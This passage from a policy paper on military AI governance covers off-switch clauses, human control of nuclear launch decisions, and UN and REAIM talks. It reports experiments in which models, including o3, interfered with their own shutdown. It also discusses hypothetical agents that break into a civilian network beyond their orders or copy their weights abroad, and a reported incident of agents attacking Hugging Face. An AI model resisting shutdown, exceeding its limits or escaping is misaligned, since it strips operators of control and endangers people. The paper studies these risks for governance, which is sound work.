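Reliable deactivation also means little without a deadline. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, the alarm came eight days after the agents' activity had peaked, so a faster stop command would hardly have helped. The ability to detect problems is the important part of paragraph J for that incident, but it attracts much less attention than the ability to deactivate the system.

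### Whether models accept being shut down

Researchers have tested the fourth step directly. In 2025 Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, of the research group Palisade, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when the prompt did not mention allowing it, and in 7 of 100 when the prompt told the model to allow it. The group's larger study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), covers 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. The rate of interference varied greatly between models and reached 97% in the worst case, even with an explicit instruction not to interfere.

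Researchers disagree about why the models resisted shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argue in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and had to guess which mattered more. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. The Palisade researchers found that clearer instructions generally reduced resistance, but some models still resisted.

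The ambiguity explanation is probably right for much of the behaviour. That is reassuring about the models' goals, if they have any, but less reassuring for a military operator, because orders in war often conflict and nobody can write a priority rule for every pair of them in advance. The Palisade study also found, surprisingly, that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that an operator sets before any task begins, so a defence ministry would naturally put its shutdown rule there.

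These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to any system that an armed force would buy today. They do show how much a shutdown's success depends on whether the switch needs the model's cooperation. If the other three steps each work 95% of the time but the model allows the shutdown in only 21 runs of 100, as o3 did without an instruction to allow it, the four-step chain succeeds about 18% of the time. A switch that cuts the power or removes the agent's credentials from outside doesn't need the model's cooperation, provided that the agent has no control over the switch. Neither the Declaration nor the December text requires the switch to be outside the agent's control.

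### Applying the clause to the three cases

The cyber agent that breaks into a telephone company is the clearest match, because it is a military AI capability behaving in an unintended way. The duty officer can end the run, so the unit has the ability to respond. But it lacks the ability to detect the break-in, and learns of it only from the company's complaint. Steene and Jenks say that safeguards should be stricter where failures would have more serious consequences, and cutting telephone service in a neutral country is serious. On a fair reading, the unit has not met the standard in paragraph J, even though it can stop the agent. In the version where the run cannot be ended, the unit also falls short on the response.

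The clause is more useful for preventing the logistics agent's escape than for responding to it. Deactivating the "deployed" system would not stop the escaped copy, which nobody deployed. But Steene and Jenks note that safeguards may operate at any stage of a system's life, including design. A ministry that took paragraph J seriously could therefore restrict the link to the cloud provider and keep the weights where the agent cannot reach them. Once the copy is running abroad, the ministry needs help from the server's owner, and the Declaration gives it no right to that help.

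In the escalation case, the drift towards war is an unintended consequence, which states should be able to "detect and avoid". But the clause calls for a response only when systems show unintended behaviour, and both advisers behave as intended. The Defense Innovation Board's wording on escalation might have addressed this more directly, although it too required the behaviour to be unintended. Switching off an adviser would also leave the aircraft dispersed and the missile units on alert, because officers gave those orders. If one of the two rivals is Russia or China, the Declaration does not apply to that rival's adviser.

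### The cost of an off switch in combat

Armed forces have good reasons to be wary of a switch that deactivates a system too easily. An enemy who steals the codes can use it. If the system stops automatically whenever it loses contact with headquarters, an enemy can stop it without the codes by jamming the link. An enemy might also feed the system strange inputs until it behaves oddly and its own monitor shuts it down.

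False alarms would shut down systems that an army needs. If an army runs 100 systems around the clock, and the monitor wrongly stops each of them once in 1,000 hours on average, there will be 2.4 false shutdowns a day. A single false shutdown of air defences during a missile attack could lead to many deaths. Requiring a second officer to confirm each shutdown would reduce the number of false ones, but it would also slow the response when the alarm is real.

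Steene and Jenks offer space rockets as a model for deactivating military AI, because automatic systems can detect a rocket in trouble and destroy it faster than a human controller could. The comparison understates the harm that switching off a military system can do, because a rocket that has left its course is of no use to anyone, whereas an air-defence battery with one faulty function may still be protecting a city. It may be safer to stop the battery firing by itself but let it keep tracking aircraft while a human crew takes over the launch decisions. The word "disengaging" in paragraph J is broad enough to permit this. The arrangement works only if the crew still practises without the AI, which takes time and money that the AI was supposed to save.

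Deactivation would do less military harm for the systems in the three cases. Stopping the cyber agent might end an intelligence operation and leave traces in the enemy's network, and without the logistics agent, staff would have to plan deliveries by hand. Switching off an adviser in a crisis is more awkward because officers may rely on it for warning, but it does not disarm anyone. For software of this kind, the military objection is a reason to protect the switch well, but it does not justify leaving the switch out.

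Paragraph J calls for "appropriate" safeguards, which leaves each government to decide how to balance safety against military need in its weapons. Steene and Jenks argue that more dangerous systems should have stricter safeguards. But the most dangerous systems are often also the ones a commander most needs in the middle of a battle, and a government could cite that need to justify giving them the weakest off switch.

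## Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons

When the United States revised its Political Declaration in 2023, it removed a sentence on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. A year later, the American and Chinese presidents agreed on a shorter sentence about the same subject. For the final order to launch, the agreed sentence is more or less the one norm against losing control to AI that the leading military powers share. But it leaves out nearly everything a machine might do before that order, such as detecting an apparent attack, interpreting it and recommending a response.

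### From "informing and executing" to "the decision"

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring such weapons. The three countries promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the people and software that provide leaders with information for those decisions.

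The February 2023 draft of the Political Declaration used the same wording, but as something that every endorsing state "should" do. The November version omitted the sentence, so endorsing the Declaration today involves no nuclear commitment. The most likely reason for the omission is that almost none of the countries the United States hoped to recruit had nuclear weapons, so the sentence would have required nothing of them but risked an argument about nuclear policy.

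Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes this as the first such agreement between the two countries, following months of reported resistance. The wording no longer mentions informing or executing that decision. A government could therefore let software detect an attack, judge its severity and recommend a retaliatory strike, and still comply as long as a person made the decision.

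Russia has signed neither text. Its nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president but leaves open what role AI may play in preparing the information he sees beforehand. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. According to officers who worked on it, Perimeter could pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership had stopped communicating. The crew would then make the final decision.

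North Korea is the clearest exception. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the command system, though "automatic" may refer to standing orders for officers rather than to a machine. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily publish a rule on how it would decide to use them.

### Why supporters of human control voted no

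In the autumn of 2025, Mexico proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, meaning the sensors, networks, headquarters and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States (United Nations, 2025, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*).

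Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons (almost certainly, in Israel's case). No nuclear-weapon state voted in favour, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. China was not one of the nine, so it must have abstained.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they contain AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they put this into practice. It also calls on disarmament bodies and treaty meetings to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures.

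The no votes seem to reflect two different objections. The United States and Russia voted on the same day against the Assembly's resolutions on military AI in general and on lethal autonomous weapons. In explaining its vote on military AI in general, the United States warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (quoted in Klare). That objection would apply equally well to the nuclear resolution.

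It cannot explain the British and French votes, because both countries co-sponsored the resolution on military AI, as Bruun and colleagues record. Their objection must concern something in the nuclear text, and they may have objected more to its form than to its scope. Early-warning satellites and communication links have relied on automatic processing for decades, so a literal demand for human control over all of it might be impossible to meet, but the promise Britain and France made in 2022 is nearly as broad. As for the form, the Assembly was making a demand about their nuclear forces, asking them to publish how they operate those forces, and tying both to the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons, a phrase that appears in each of the three paragraphs addressed to states. This explanation is an inference from the wording and the voting pattern, but it fits RSIS's view that the vote reflects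 the nuclear states' concerns about outside regulation of their weapons.

China's abstention is consistent with accepting human control of the decision while never having promised human control of everything around it. The vote therefore shows that these states' agreement ends at the launch decision, not that any of them wants a machine to launch its missiles. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* likewise describes the resolution as a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

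### What governments did with it in 2026

The NPT review conference that ended in May 2026 was a natural place to build on the resolution, because the Assembly had mentioned meetings of treaty parties. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a reference volume prepared for that year's meetings, reprints the resolution's operative paragraphs. But Jiji Press (2026) reports that the conference failed to reach consensus, so it produced no agreed commitment on AI or any other subject.

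The resolution also put the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session. At that session, on 19 October, Indian delegate Manish Tewari said that India holds to the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He added that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions", but the principle, like the sentence from Lima, covers only the decision to use the weapons.

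Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and each meeting was a chance to repeat the commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Before the first, in Beijing in May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that they reaffirm the commitment and perhaps extend it. Analysts quoted by the South China Morning Post thought more detailed talks on it were possible. Neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned technology issues, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Trump claimed a "very positive response" to his ideas on denuclearisation, but Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign minister's statement did not mention nuclear arms control.

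At the White House in September, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on it (*‘Under human control’*, The Business Times, 2026). The two governments also announced a channel for AI incidents.

The closest thing to a reaffirmation came from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account is vaguer, with the state news agency Xinhua reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

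Bessent's version implicitly covers the nuclear decisions in the Lima commitment, because a nuclear strike is a major military operation. But it is weaker in that a human can be involved in an operation without controlling it. It is also one official's description in a television interview, not a text that both governments issued. Washington and Beijing have reaffirmed the general idea, but the public accounts do not show them repeating the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons.

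Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi later that day for a three-way summit that could have brought Russia in. Their joint declaration repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The terms described there and in The Financial Express' *Nuclear risks, supply of petroleum* cover refined fuel and the immunity of state officials, but not AI.

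### Launch, warning and advice

Before a leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, sensors detect something, analysts or software interpret it, and advisers present options. The armed forces then carry out the leader's order. AI could be used at any of these steps, and the statements differ mainly in how many of them they cover.

| Statement | Warning and analysis | Advice | Decision | Carrying out the order |
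| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Covered if "critical to informing" the decision | Covered on the same condition | Covered | Covered if critical |
| US and China, 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Doubtful |
| General Assembly, 2025 | Covered | Covered if the software is part of the command system | Covered | Covered |
| India, 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Doubtful |
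| US and China, 2026, in Bessent's account | Not covered | Not covered | A human must be "involved" | Doubtful |

All five texts agree in covering the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the two broader ones have weaknesses. The General Assembly's resolution is a recommendation, and the main nuclear powers rejected it or declined to support it. The 2022 promise is not legally binding, and the "involvement" it refers to could mean no more than an officer watching a screen.

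The omission of warning and advice matters because governments have good reasons to use machines for these tasks, while few would want a machine to order a launch. A warning centre receives far more data than its staff can read, and a missile may arrive within half an hour. Klare notes that many experts, including former military officials, fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making systems and lead to a hasty launch. This could happen even if no software were connected to the launch controls.

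### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a warning system reports every hour whether a nuclear attack has begun, and the chance that one begins in any given hour is one in a million. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the hours without one. These figures are invented, but most people would call such a system excellent.

Now the system raises an alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a real attack is

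(0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. It may be easier to picture a million hours, which is roughly 114 years. One of those hours contains an attack, and the system almost certainly detects it. The other 999,999 produce about 1,000 false alarms, or nearly nine a year. An officer who sees "99% detection" on the specification and concludes that an alarm is 99% likely to be real has made an error of a factor of about 1,000.

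If an independent radar with the same error rates also reports an attack, the probability that the attack is real rises from 0.1% to about 50%. A third independent alarm would raise it to 99.9%. This is why warning centres want confirmation from sensors that work on different physical principles.

An AI system can make one piece of evidence look like two. Suppose the second "confirmation" comes from a language model that processed the satellite's output and classified it as consistent with an attack. If the model adds no information, the probability is still 0.1%, but the duty officer's screen now shows two sources that agree, one of them with a fluent explanation.

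The credibility of an alarm depends as much on how likely an attack was beforehand as on the sensors. In a crisis where the chance of an attack in the next hour is one in a thousand, a single alarm from the original system implies a probability of about 50%. An AI adviser that overstates the danger of a crisis therefore makes every later alarm look more credible, even if it never comments on the alarms.

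Better software could also make the world safer. If AI reduced the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, the centre would have about one false alarm a year instead of nine. The probability that an alarm was real would still be only about 1%. But a crew that sees one alarm a year has less practice at doubting alarms and may find the rare one more convincing. Still, fewer false alarms are a considerable benefit, which would be lost if a rule banned AI from warning systems altogether.

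### A human who decides but depends on the machine

A person can make the decision in every legal sense and still contribute almost nothing to it. Suppose an officer reviews each alarm and tells the president whether it looks genuine. If she judges the alarms independently of the machine and is right 99% of the time about both real and false ones, her confirmation raises the probability that an attack is under way from 0.1% to about 9%. Most importantly, she stops 99 of every 100 false alarms.

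Suppose instead that she trusts the machine so much that she confirms whatever it reports in 95% of cases and uses her own judgement only in the other 5%. She then confirms about 95% of the false alarms. Her confirmation raises the probability of a real attack only from 0.099% to 0.104%, so it adds almost no information. In both cases, the president hears that an experienced officer has checked the warning, and the organisation chart is the same.

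Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. The General Assembly's resolution mentions it, but oddly treats it as a defect in the software, listing "cognitive and automation biases impacting training data and algorithmic design". The officer's own bias matters more here, and better training data would not remove it. If anything, a more accurate system gives her better reasons to stop checking. The resolution comes closer to the problem in another passage, about AI distorting the setting in which people decide and shortening the time they have to respond.

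Stanislav Petrov's case shows that judging a warning independently requires information from outside the system that issued it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States, then several more. Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and he knew that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The alarm was indeed false, apparently because the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhaust.

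Petrov had a reason to doubt the alarm that was independent of the system that raised it. An AI assistant might have given him the same reason faster. Or it might have combined all the data into a single assessment, noted that radar would not be expected to detect anything so early in an attack, and reported high confidence that an attack was under way. That assessment would have been wrong, even though no statement in it was obviously false. With a few minutes left, a leader would find it very hard to tell a good summary from a bad one, because checking would mean reading the data that the summary was meant to replace.

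Militaries can measure a radar's error rate, at least roughly, over years of peacetime operation, but nobody has a comparable record for a frontier model's advice in a nuclear crisis. In simulated crises, the same model's recommendation changed when researchers changed only the order of the options.

### The three cases

The nuclear norm does not apply to the cyber agent that breaks into the telephone company, because nobody is deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon. The case would come closer to the norm if the hostile air-defence network that the agent is mapping also carried data for nuclear early warning. If the agent switched off a logging tool there, the rival might think its enemy was blinding it before a strike. The side that launched the agent would still have kept full human control over its own nuclear weapons, so it would have honoured every statement in the table. The General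 Assembly's resolution deals with control over command systems, but the obvious reading is that each state must control its own systems, not that it must keep its agents out of other states' systems.

The logistics agent that copies itself abroad also falls outside the norm. Even if the model came from a nuclear headquarters, the copy would have no authority to launch anything, so the government could still truthfully say that humans decide on nuclear use. The escape might reveal how the headquarters analyses warnings, which would be a serious loss of secrets and might help an enemy learn how to deceive the original model.

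A nuclear norm ought to be most useful for the two advisory systems in the escalation case. If the missile units placed on higher alert carry nuclear warheads, two systems that worked as instructed and a few busy officers have brought two nuclear forces closer to war. But the Lima sentence does not apply, because raising an alert level is not a decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 wording might apply if the advice counts as critical to informing a later decision, which is arguable. Even then, the requirement may already have been met, since officers were "involved" at every step.

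The escalation also affects the president's final decision, which remains under human control. After ninety minutes, the two systems have helped to make an attack more likely, and both sides have good reason to think so. If the hourly chance of an attack rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, an ordinary false alarm that the president would have dismissed in the morning will, by the afternoon, seem to have an even chance of being a real attack.

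### Why agreement was possible

The Lima commitment requires leaders to give up very little. A president who let software launch nuclear weapons would give away the greatest power of the office, and few presidents want to do that. The commitment also leaves out the questions that have occupied the autonomous weapons talks for years. It does not define AI, require inspections or restrict any equipment that either country plans to buy. Leaders can explain it to the public in ten words.

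Chatham House argues that the US-Chinese statement reduced concern that major nuclear powers might automate launch decisions and, perhaps more importantly, showed that they could agree on the subject at all. If each side fears that the other is building an automatic launch system, each has an incentive to build one first, and even an unverified statement weakens that incentive somewhat. The reported months of resistance also suggest that Beijing or Washington saw some disadvantage in making the statement.

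The main strategic argument against the norm is that a state may want its enemy to believe that retaliation is certain even if a first strike kills its leaders. Perimeter served that purpose, and North Korea's law seems to as well. Governments with secure submarines need such an arrangement less because some of their weapons and crews would survive. The norm is therefore weakest for states that doubt their forces could survive a first strike, and those states are probably also the most likely to react badly to a false alarm.

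### Whether anyone can check it

Satellite images show how many missile silos a state has, but not whether a person or a program gives the order to launch. To check that, inspectors would need access to the software, communication links and launch procedures, which are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. A government could also install different software after the inspection.

Even an inspector with complete access could confirm only that the system formally requires a human to turn a key. It would be hard to tell whether that person would refuse to turn it when the machine was wrong. The inspector would have to watch exercises that included false alarms the crew did not expect, and no nuclear state is likely to let a rival watch its officers make mistakes.

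Weaker forms of assurance are more realistic. States could publish their doctrines, as the Assembly asked, so that others could notice a later change. Chatham House proposes that one side share its analysis of particular systems on the other side, including the risks it sees in them, so that the other side can comment or correct its assumptions. The other side could lie, so this would not be strict verification, but it could correct honest mistakes, such as the belief that a rival's new planning tool has authority to launch nuclear weapons.

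Weak assurance of human control may be enough for the decision to launch, because leaders want to keep that power anyway. It is much less likely to be enough for systems that warn of attacks and advise leaders, where the need for speed gives every government a reason to rely on machines more than it admits.

### How far it could stretch

The most valuable extension would cover the evidence for a decision as well as the decision itself. A modest rule could require at least two independent sources before anyone treats a warning as confirmed, and could forbid counting an AI system's reading of one sensor as a second source. It could also require analysts to record their own assessment before they see the AI system's. Neither measure would ban AI from warning centres, and both address the failures in the worked example. The United States, Britain and France could adopt them as an interpretation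 of "informing", a word they have already accepted.

China would be harder to persuade, since it has promised only human control of the decision and has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals, according to The Korea Times. But the rule would limit the use of software rather than the number of warheads, so Beijing's usual objection that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two need not apply. Working-level officials from all three countries will stay in contact after Shenzhen, according to the same report. If the promised dialogue on nuclear risks ever begins, it would be a suitable place to bring Russia into the existing statement.

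Bessent's account suggests a norm that covers all major military operations, not just nuclear weapons. This would be much broader, but it would require very little if a human only had to be "involved". Each of the officers who approved a higher alert in the escalation case would have met that standard. It is also unclear whether a "major" operation would include a raised alert, a cyber intrusion or any other step that a government takes before it thinks it is at war.

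## The wider talks on AI in the military domain

A raised alert or a cyber intrusion need not involve a weapon, so most of the rules on autonomous and nuclear weapons do not apply to either. Two diplomatic processes are broad enough to cover both. The first is in the UN General Assembly, where South Korea and the Netherlands have sponsored a resolution on AI in the military domain every autumn since 2024. The second is the series of REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the same two countries started. Documents from both processes mention a loss of control, but the diplomats who drafted them probably did not always mean what AI researchers mean by the phrase.

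### Growing votes, shrinking signatures

The Assembly's first resolution, 79/239, asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views on military AI, particularly on areas other than autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft in 2024 by 165 votes to 2. North Korea and Russia voted against it. Klare notes that the United States voted in favour that year but against the 2025 resolution. Burundi and Israel also voted against the 2025 resolution, according to the United Nations, while Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

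The American reversal barely changed the number of votes in favour. In committee, that number fell to 163 in 2025 (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*) and rose to 171 on 30 October 2026 (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). The full Assembly votes after the committee, as it did in December on both earlier resolutions.

These majorities show that nearly every government is willing to discuss military AI, but they reveal much less about what governments would accept, because the resolutions ask for little more than discussion. The 2025 resolution led to informal exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had instructions to support the meeting and write a factual summary for the committee, but these did not include drafting rules.

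The United States did not attend, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The participants considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on none of these, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measures, but most thought further consultations would be useful. The October 2026 resolution provides for a "structured dialogue", which sounds more regular than an informal exchange. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the June meeting could lead to a permanent forum, though not easily, because the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

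Support for the declarations from the REAIM summits, by contrast, has fallen. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed the Call to Action from The Hague in 2023. A similar number backed the Blueprint for Action from Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 80 states present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. France, Germany, Britain and Ukraine signed, according to Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, a Norwegian account based on Reuters. By that account, many governments hesitated because of rivalry between the powers and strained relations between Washington and its European allies. Officials also feared that a state that restrained itself would fall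 behind rivals that did not.

### Two meanings of "loss of control"

The table compares the wording of three documents. The UN secretary-general's report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (United Nations, 2025), summarises what governments told him. The A Coruña text is *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026).

| Document | Control | Behaviour | Escalation | Future systems |
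| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft of resolution 79/239 (2024), list of risks | Nothing | Nothing | Miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation | Nothing |
| Secretary-general's summary of state views (2025) | "loss of human control" | "Unintended behaviour, diverging from design parameters" | Unintended escalation through speed, scale or technical failure | Nothing specific |
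| *Pathways to Action* (2026) | "loss of control" | "unanticipated, emergent behaviours" | Miscalculation and unintended escalation | Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence |

"Loss of control" can describe a choice or a failure. In arms control, diplomats often use it when an armed force lets a machine decide whom to attack, even if the commander intended this and the machine works perfectly. Researchers who study frontier models usually mean that the operators want to correct or stop a system and cannot. Requiring an officer to approve every strike would prevent the deliberate handover, but it would not stop an agent from ignoring its limits while mapping a network, because no strike takes place.

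The governments that replied to the secretary-general seem to have been thinking mainly of the handover. The summary lists loss of human control together with increasing autonomy, "especially in the context of the use of force". In his own conclusions, the secretary-general put human responsibility and accountability first among the challenges. The entry on unintended behaviour is closer to the researchers' meaning, but it is one of a dozen technological problems in a list that also includes design flaws, vulnerability to cyberattacks, energy consumption and reliance on outside suppliers. The entry doesn't distinguish an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from a badly calibrated sensor.

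*Pathways to Action* does not define "loss of control" either, but one paragraph is about the researchers' problem. In it, *Pathways to Action* asks states to anticipate advances in AI that "may outpace assurance methods", including artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them). Assurance means evidence, mostly from tests, that a system will do what it should. If capabilities outpace that evidence, an armed force cannot know whether its agent will stay within its orders, no matter who formally approves the strikes. This paragraph is surprising in a document for defence ministries, since superintelligence rarely comes up in arms control.

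The practical advice is weaker than the diagnosis. On emergent behaviours, the text asks states to "recognise the need to consider the potential risks", which stops short of asking them to assess those risks. The concern was not new in 2026, since the 2024 Blueprint, according to Afina, had called for safeguards against malfunction and unintended consequences. The American-led Political Declaration has a clause on deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways, but neither the A Coruña text nor the secretary-general's summary has an equivalent.

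### Who raised the problem

By the deadline in April 2025, 31 states and the European Union had sent the secretary-general their views. China, Russia, India, Israel, Britain and France replied, but the United States did not. The summary of the states' replies has 51 numbered paragraphs, which mention loss of human control once and unintended behaviour twice. Three paragraphs mention escalation as a danger, and a fourth suggests that AI could help to calm conflicts. None of the 51 mentions misalignment, AI agents, artificial general intelligence or systems that copy themselves.

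This is a count of words in a summary, not of governments. The summary attributes escalation and several other concerns only to "several States", and often attributes a view to no one, so readers can't tell which of the 31 raised what. The UN officials who read all the replies could also have left out a point that only one or two governments made. The search does show that misalignment was not a common enough concern for them to include it.

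Argentina's reply suggests why. It lists four challenges: less time for human decisions and a lower threshold for using force; undetected bias; the spread of autonomous systems to armed groups; and inequality between states. Argentina wants lethal uses clearly distinguished from non-lethal ones, which it calls legitimate and valuable. Its priorities for non-lethal uses include logistics, cyberdefence and strategic planning. A government that reasoned this way would probably class all three systems in the test cases as legitimate non-lethal uses. The secretary-general's summary likewise lists logistics among the benefits of AI, under applications with no direct link to combat.

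UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, consulted more widely during 2025, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Afina attended all five consultations and reports that participants in every region worried about armed groups obtaining AI, about escalation, about AI combined with cyber operations, and about dual-use technology and supply chains. Artificial general intelligence appears in her report's list of abbreviations but not in its executive summary. The summary groups views by theme rather than by country, so, like the secretary-general's, it can't be used to count the states that hold a view.

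The consultations also included a tabletop exercise with a fictional scenario. Participants set priorities for the assurances they would want when buying electronic warfare systems, swarms of surveillance drones and decision-support systems. They then discussed how to respond to an incident and manage the resulting crisis, which is useful practice for the escalation case.

All of this happened before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the Geneva exchanges ended less than four weeks before the attack peaked. Klare's account of the exchanges includes concern about errors, malfunctions and faster decisions, but nothing about agents that exceed their instructions or copy themselves. The structured dialogue will give delegates a better opportunity to discuss the attack.

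There have been some signs of wider concern since then. In October, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the UN was launching an initiative on military AI because of fears that the technology could threaten humanity. But at a conference in Seoul the following month, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned of the familiar risks of new vulnerabilities, miscalculation and unintended escalation (Oh, *S. Korea, U.N. discuss N. Korean nuclear issue, military AI*). She also named finding appropriate forums for dialogue as a priority, so the UN itself does not regard the choice of forum as settled.

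### Why these talks can reach decision support and agents

The Assembly's resolutions address the military domain as a whole, while the weapons talks are limited to weapons, so a government can end the discussion there by showing that its software is not part of one. When South Korea presented the 2025 text of the resolution, its delegate said the exchanges would cover "all aspects of AI use in the military domain", according to a United Nations transcript. Delegates can therefore discuss a cyber agent without first proving that it is armed, or a cut telephone line without first proving that it counts as an attack.

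Participants in Geneva used this freedom to discuss the Maven Smart System, which American forces used to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026, and software that recommends courses of action to commanders. *Pathways to Action* says that decision-support systems such as these should "support, not replace" human judgement, and that the degree of human involvement should reflect, among other things, how well trained and how tired the people are.

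The wider talks also cover more of a system's life cycle. REAIM asks states to apply its principles from the earliest planning through development and monitoring to decommissioning, whereas the weapons talks dropped references to design and development from their final report. Companies can also take part, both at the summits and in the Assembly's exchanges. The engineers who trained a model can probably explain better than a foreign ministry why it searched for passwords. According to Afina, participants in UNIDIR's consultations had come to see organised contact with industry as necessary.

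The Assembly's mandate still does not cover the civilian development of frontier models, although the secretary-general urged states to examine the blurring line between civilian AI and its military use. A delegate in the structured dialogue could ask how an armed force checks the models it buys, but would find it harder to ask how the supplier trained them.

### What the talks lack

Neither process can bind anyone, and governments disagree about whether they should. In their replies to the secretary-general, some states preferred a treaty on military AI, while others saw no need for new law at present. Several rejected even the idea of norms, rules and principles for responsible use, saying it lacked consensus. Without agreement on non-binding principles, states are far from accepting a duty to stop an AI agent that is out of control.

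The talks also lack the technical staff the problem requires, so nobody there could check a country's claim that its AI agents cannot leave their networks. UNODA organises the meetings. UNIDIR works on research and dialogue and depends on voluntary funding; seven governments and Microsoft support its technology programme. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has staff who test models themselves.

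A third weakness is the position of the major powers, which differs between the two processes. The Assembly seems to suit China better than REAIM does. China sent the secretary-general its views and did not oppose the 2025 resolution or abstain on it, but it has declined to endorse the last two REAIM texts. Many other states told UNIDIR that they preferred the UN for talks between governments. The United States supported the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024 but has since turned away from both processes. Moving the subject from REAIM to the Assembly might therefore bring in China but would not bring in the United States, and Russia would still reject binding rules in either.

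The secretary-general recommended that regional organisations develop confidence-building measures. Some regional groups already discuss military AI, including NATO and the defence ministers of Southeast Asia and the Americas. A small group of neighbours can often agree faster than 193 states, but regional talks help less with escalation between hostile powers, because the countries most likely to misread each other's systems often belong to different groups. Some governments also warned that so many initiatives could fragment the discussion.

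### What the talks offer in each test case

Both processes cover the cyber agent that breaks into the telephone company. In their replies to the secretary-general, governments proposed "clear operational boundaries and constraints to prevent unintended behaviour". A unit following this proposal would use technical controls to block routes through neutral countries, instead of relying on the agent to obey an instruction. REAIM adds that states should limit each system to the uses for which they have tested it. Tests on a closed military network would not justify using the agent on a route that crosses a civilian company's network.

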